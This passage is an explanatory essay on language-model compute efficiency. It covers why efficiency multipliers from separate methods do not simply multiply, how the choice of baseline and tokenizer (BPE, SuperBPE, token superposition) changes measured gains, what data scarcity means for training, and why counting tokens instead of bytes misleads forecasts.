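If three papers report multipliers of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2, multiplying them together gives 3.0, but a model that used all three methods would probably gain less.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from separate changes multiply. When they reversed the post-2017 changes to the transformer one at a time, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but when they reversed all of them together, the gain was only 1.33 by their fitted curves, or 2.7 by individual training runs. For the whole move from LSTMs to modern transformers, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They suggest that removing one component does extra damage because the remaining components work less well without it. The product would then count the same damage several times.

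Token-efficiency methods can overlap too. Superword tokens and token superposition both save compute by giving the trunk fewer positions for the same text, so superposition probably saves less when the tokens are already longer. Superposition also trains the model to predict several future tokens at once, as multi-token prediction does. Peng and colleagues still expect their method to complement extra prediction losses, because those losses don't increase the text processed per FLOP. They have not yet tested the combination.

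Some gains may reinforce each other. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, merging helped subword models slightly more when they had extra embeddings for pairs of tokens, though errors in the fitted curves could explain the difference.

Multiplying reported multipliers can also count the same weakness in the baselines twice. Suppose a learning rate that is too low reduces the efficiency of two baselines by a factor of 1.3 each but does not affect the new methods. Reported multipliers of 1.8 and 1.4 are then really 1.38 and 1.08, and their product is 1.49 rather than 2.52.

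The choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. By interpolation from the scores reported by Limisiewicz and colleagues, a SuperBPE model trained with about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs matches a character-level model trained with 10²⁰, a multiplier of about 7.6. For a developer who already uses ordinary BPE, the relevant multiplier is the one relative to BPE, which is 0.85 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Baselines affect growth rates in the same way. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers gets larger each year. Its multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. The multiplier grows relative to LSTMs because larger models benefit more from the transformer design, even though the algorithm stays the same.

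### When text is scarce

Token superposition saves compute by using more text, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes compute is scarcer than text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect text to be scarcer, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. They looked for the best way to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Their best recipe was to train on the text repeatedly, regularize the model to limit memorization, and combine several larger, separately trained models.

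With 200 million tokens, the recipe could match the baseline with 5.17 times less text. Training a model an eighth of the size to imitate the combined models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. Kim and colleagues predict a similar saving with more text, but 200 million tokens is very small compared with the trillions in a commercial training run.

How soon text becomes scarce depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes

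C ≈ 0.3D²

so a compute-optimal model would need all 300 trillion tokens at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. That is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, or about two and a half years of fivefold growth. At 200 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to that of many released models, the limit is 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, only about a year of growth beyond Grok 4.

Merging would make the supply of text run out sooner. With bags of six in 30% of the steps, a model of the same size trains on 2.5 times as much text for the same compute. Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, the supply would run out at a compute budget 2.5², or 6.25, times smaller. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would happen about 14 months earlier. Merging in only 10% of the steps uses 1.5 times as much text and would bring the date forward by about six months, and in the small experiments it kept most of the gain.

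These dates are rough. Developers can repeat text, generate it with other models or use lower-quality sources, and much of the 300 trillion tokens may be unsuitable for a particular model. Languages with little written material reach the limit much earlier than English.

As training text runs out, methods that get more from the same text become more attractive, such as multi-token prediction and the version of superposition that merges only the targets. Superword tokens also remain useful if the developer spends the saved compute on a larger model.

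### What developers do with the saving

A more efficient method reduces the compute needed to train a given model, but developers usually have a use for the compute it frees. If a 2.5-fold gain acts like a 2.5-fold larger budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would make both the model and its training text about 1.6 times as large. The better model would need about 60% more compute per token to run. Training a model of the original size for longer avoids this increase but improves it less.

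The amount of text a model will generate affects which method saves the most compute. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token and generation about 2N, so the two use the same compute when a model processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. The following table compares three models of the same size that reach the same loss, assuming that merging has a training multiplier of 2.5 and that SuperBPE reduces inference compute by 29%. The training multiplier of SuperBPE is either 0.95 or 0.67, the most and least favourable estimates from the larger experiments.

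| Tokens processed in use, relative to training | BPE | BPE with merging | SuperBPE, 0.95 | SuperBPE, 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 100 | 70 | 88 | 110 |
| 30 times as many | 100 | 95 | 74 | 78 |

The figures are total compute over the model's life, with the BPE model set to 100. Merging is best for a model that gets little use, and SuperBPE is best for a heavily used one, even if SuperBPE makes training much less efficient. Limisiewicz and colleagues similarly recommend longer tokens for developers who want to reduce running costs.

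Many developers now have reason to care about the second row, because agents process large amounts of text for each task. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Multi-token prediction also helps by speeding up generation.

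### Why token counts mislead forecasters

A token count and a parameter count are enough to estimate ordinary training compute with any tokenizer, but not how much text the model was trained on. Forecasters often know only one of the two counts and estimate the other with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which Limisiewicz and colleagues found holds only at a particular compression rate.

Suppose a laboratory announces that it trained a compute-optimal English model on 10 trillion tokens. The token rule implies 500 billion parameters and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the laboratory actually followed the rule of 60 bytes per parameter, the answer depends on its tokenizer:

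| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Text, in trillions of bytes | Parameters, in billions | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, 90% masked | 3.71 | 37.1 | 618 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| BPE | 4.57 | 45.7 | 762 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 61.6 | 1,027 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

For example, the BPE model's 10 trillion tokens, at 4.57 bytes each, come to 45.7 trillion bytes, and dividing by 60 gives 762 billion parameters. With SuperBPE, the forecaster would underestimate compute by half, an error equal to about five months of growth in training budgets. The byte rule is uncertain at this scale because it comes from much smaller training runs.

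The same problem affects estimates of the remaining text. If the 300 trillion tokens average 4.57 bytes, they contain about 1,370 trillion bytes. A SuperBPE tokenizer would turn this text into 223 trillion tokens, and a tokenizer that averages 3.5 bytes per token would turn it into 392 trillion. Forecasters should therefore convert both a laboratory's token count and the estimated supply into bytes before comparing them.

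Token superposition makes even compute estimates unreliable. Peng and colleagues' merged 10-billion-parameter model has 1 billion active parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. But most of the text arrived in bags of 16 tokens, so the model's trunk processed only about 420 billion positions. The actual compute was about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a fifth of that estimate.

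Usage statistics can mislead in a similar way. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the number of tokens a service processed could have risen by a third with no increase in use.

Tokenizers also complicate a recent proposal for slowing AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits would need to use loss per byte on the same text, because a laboratory could otherwise lower its loss per token just by switching to shorter tokens.
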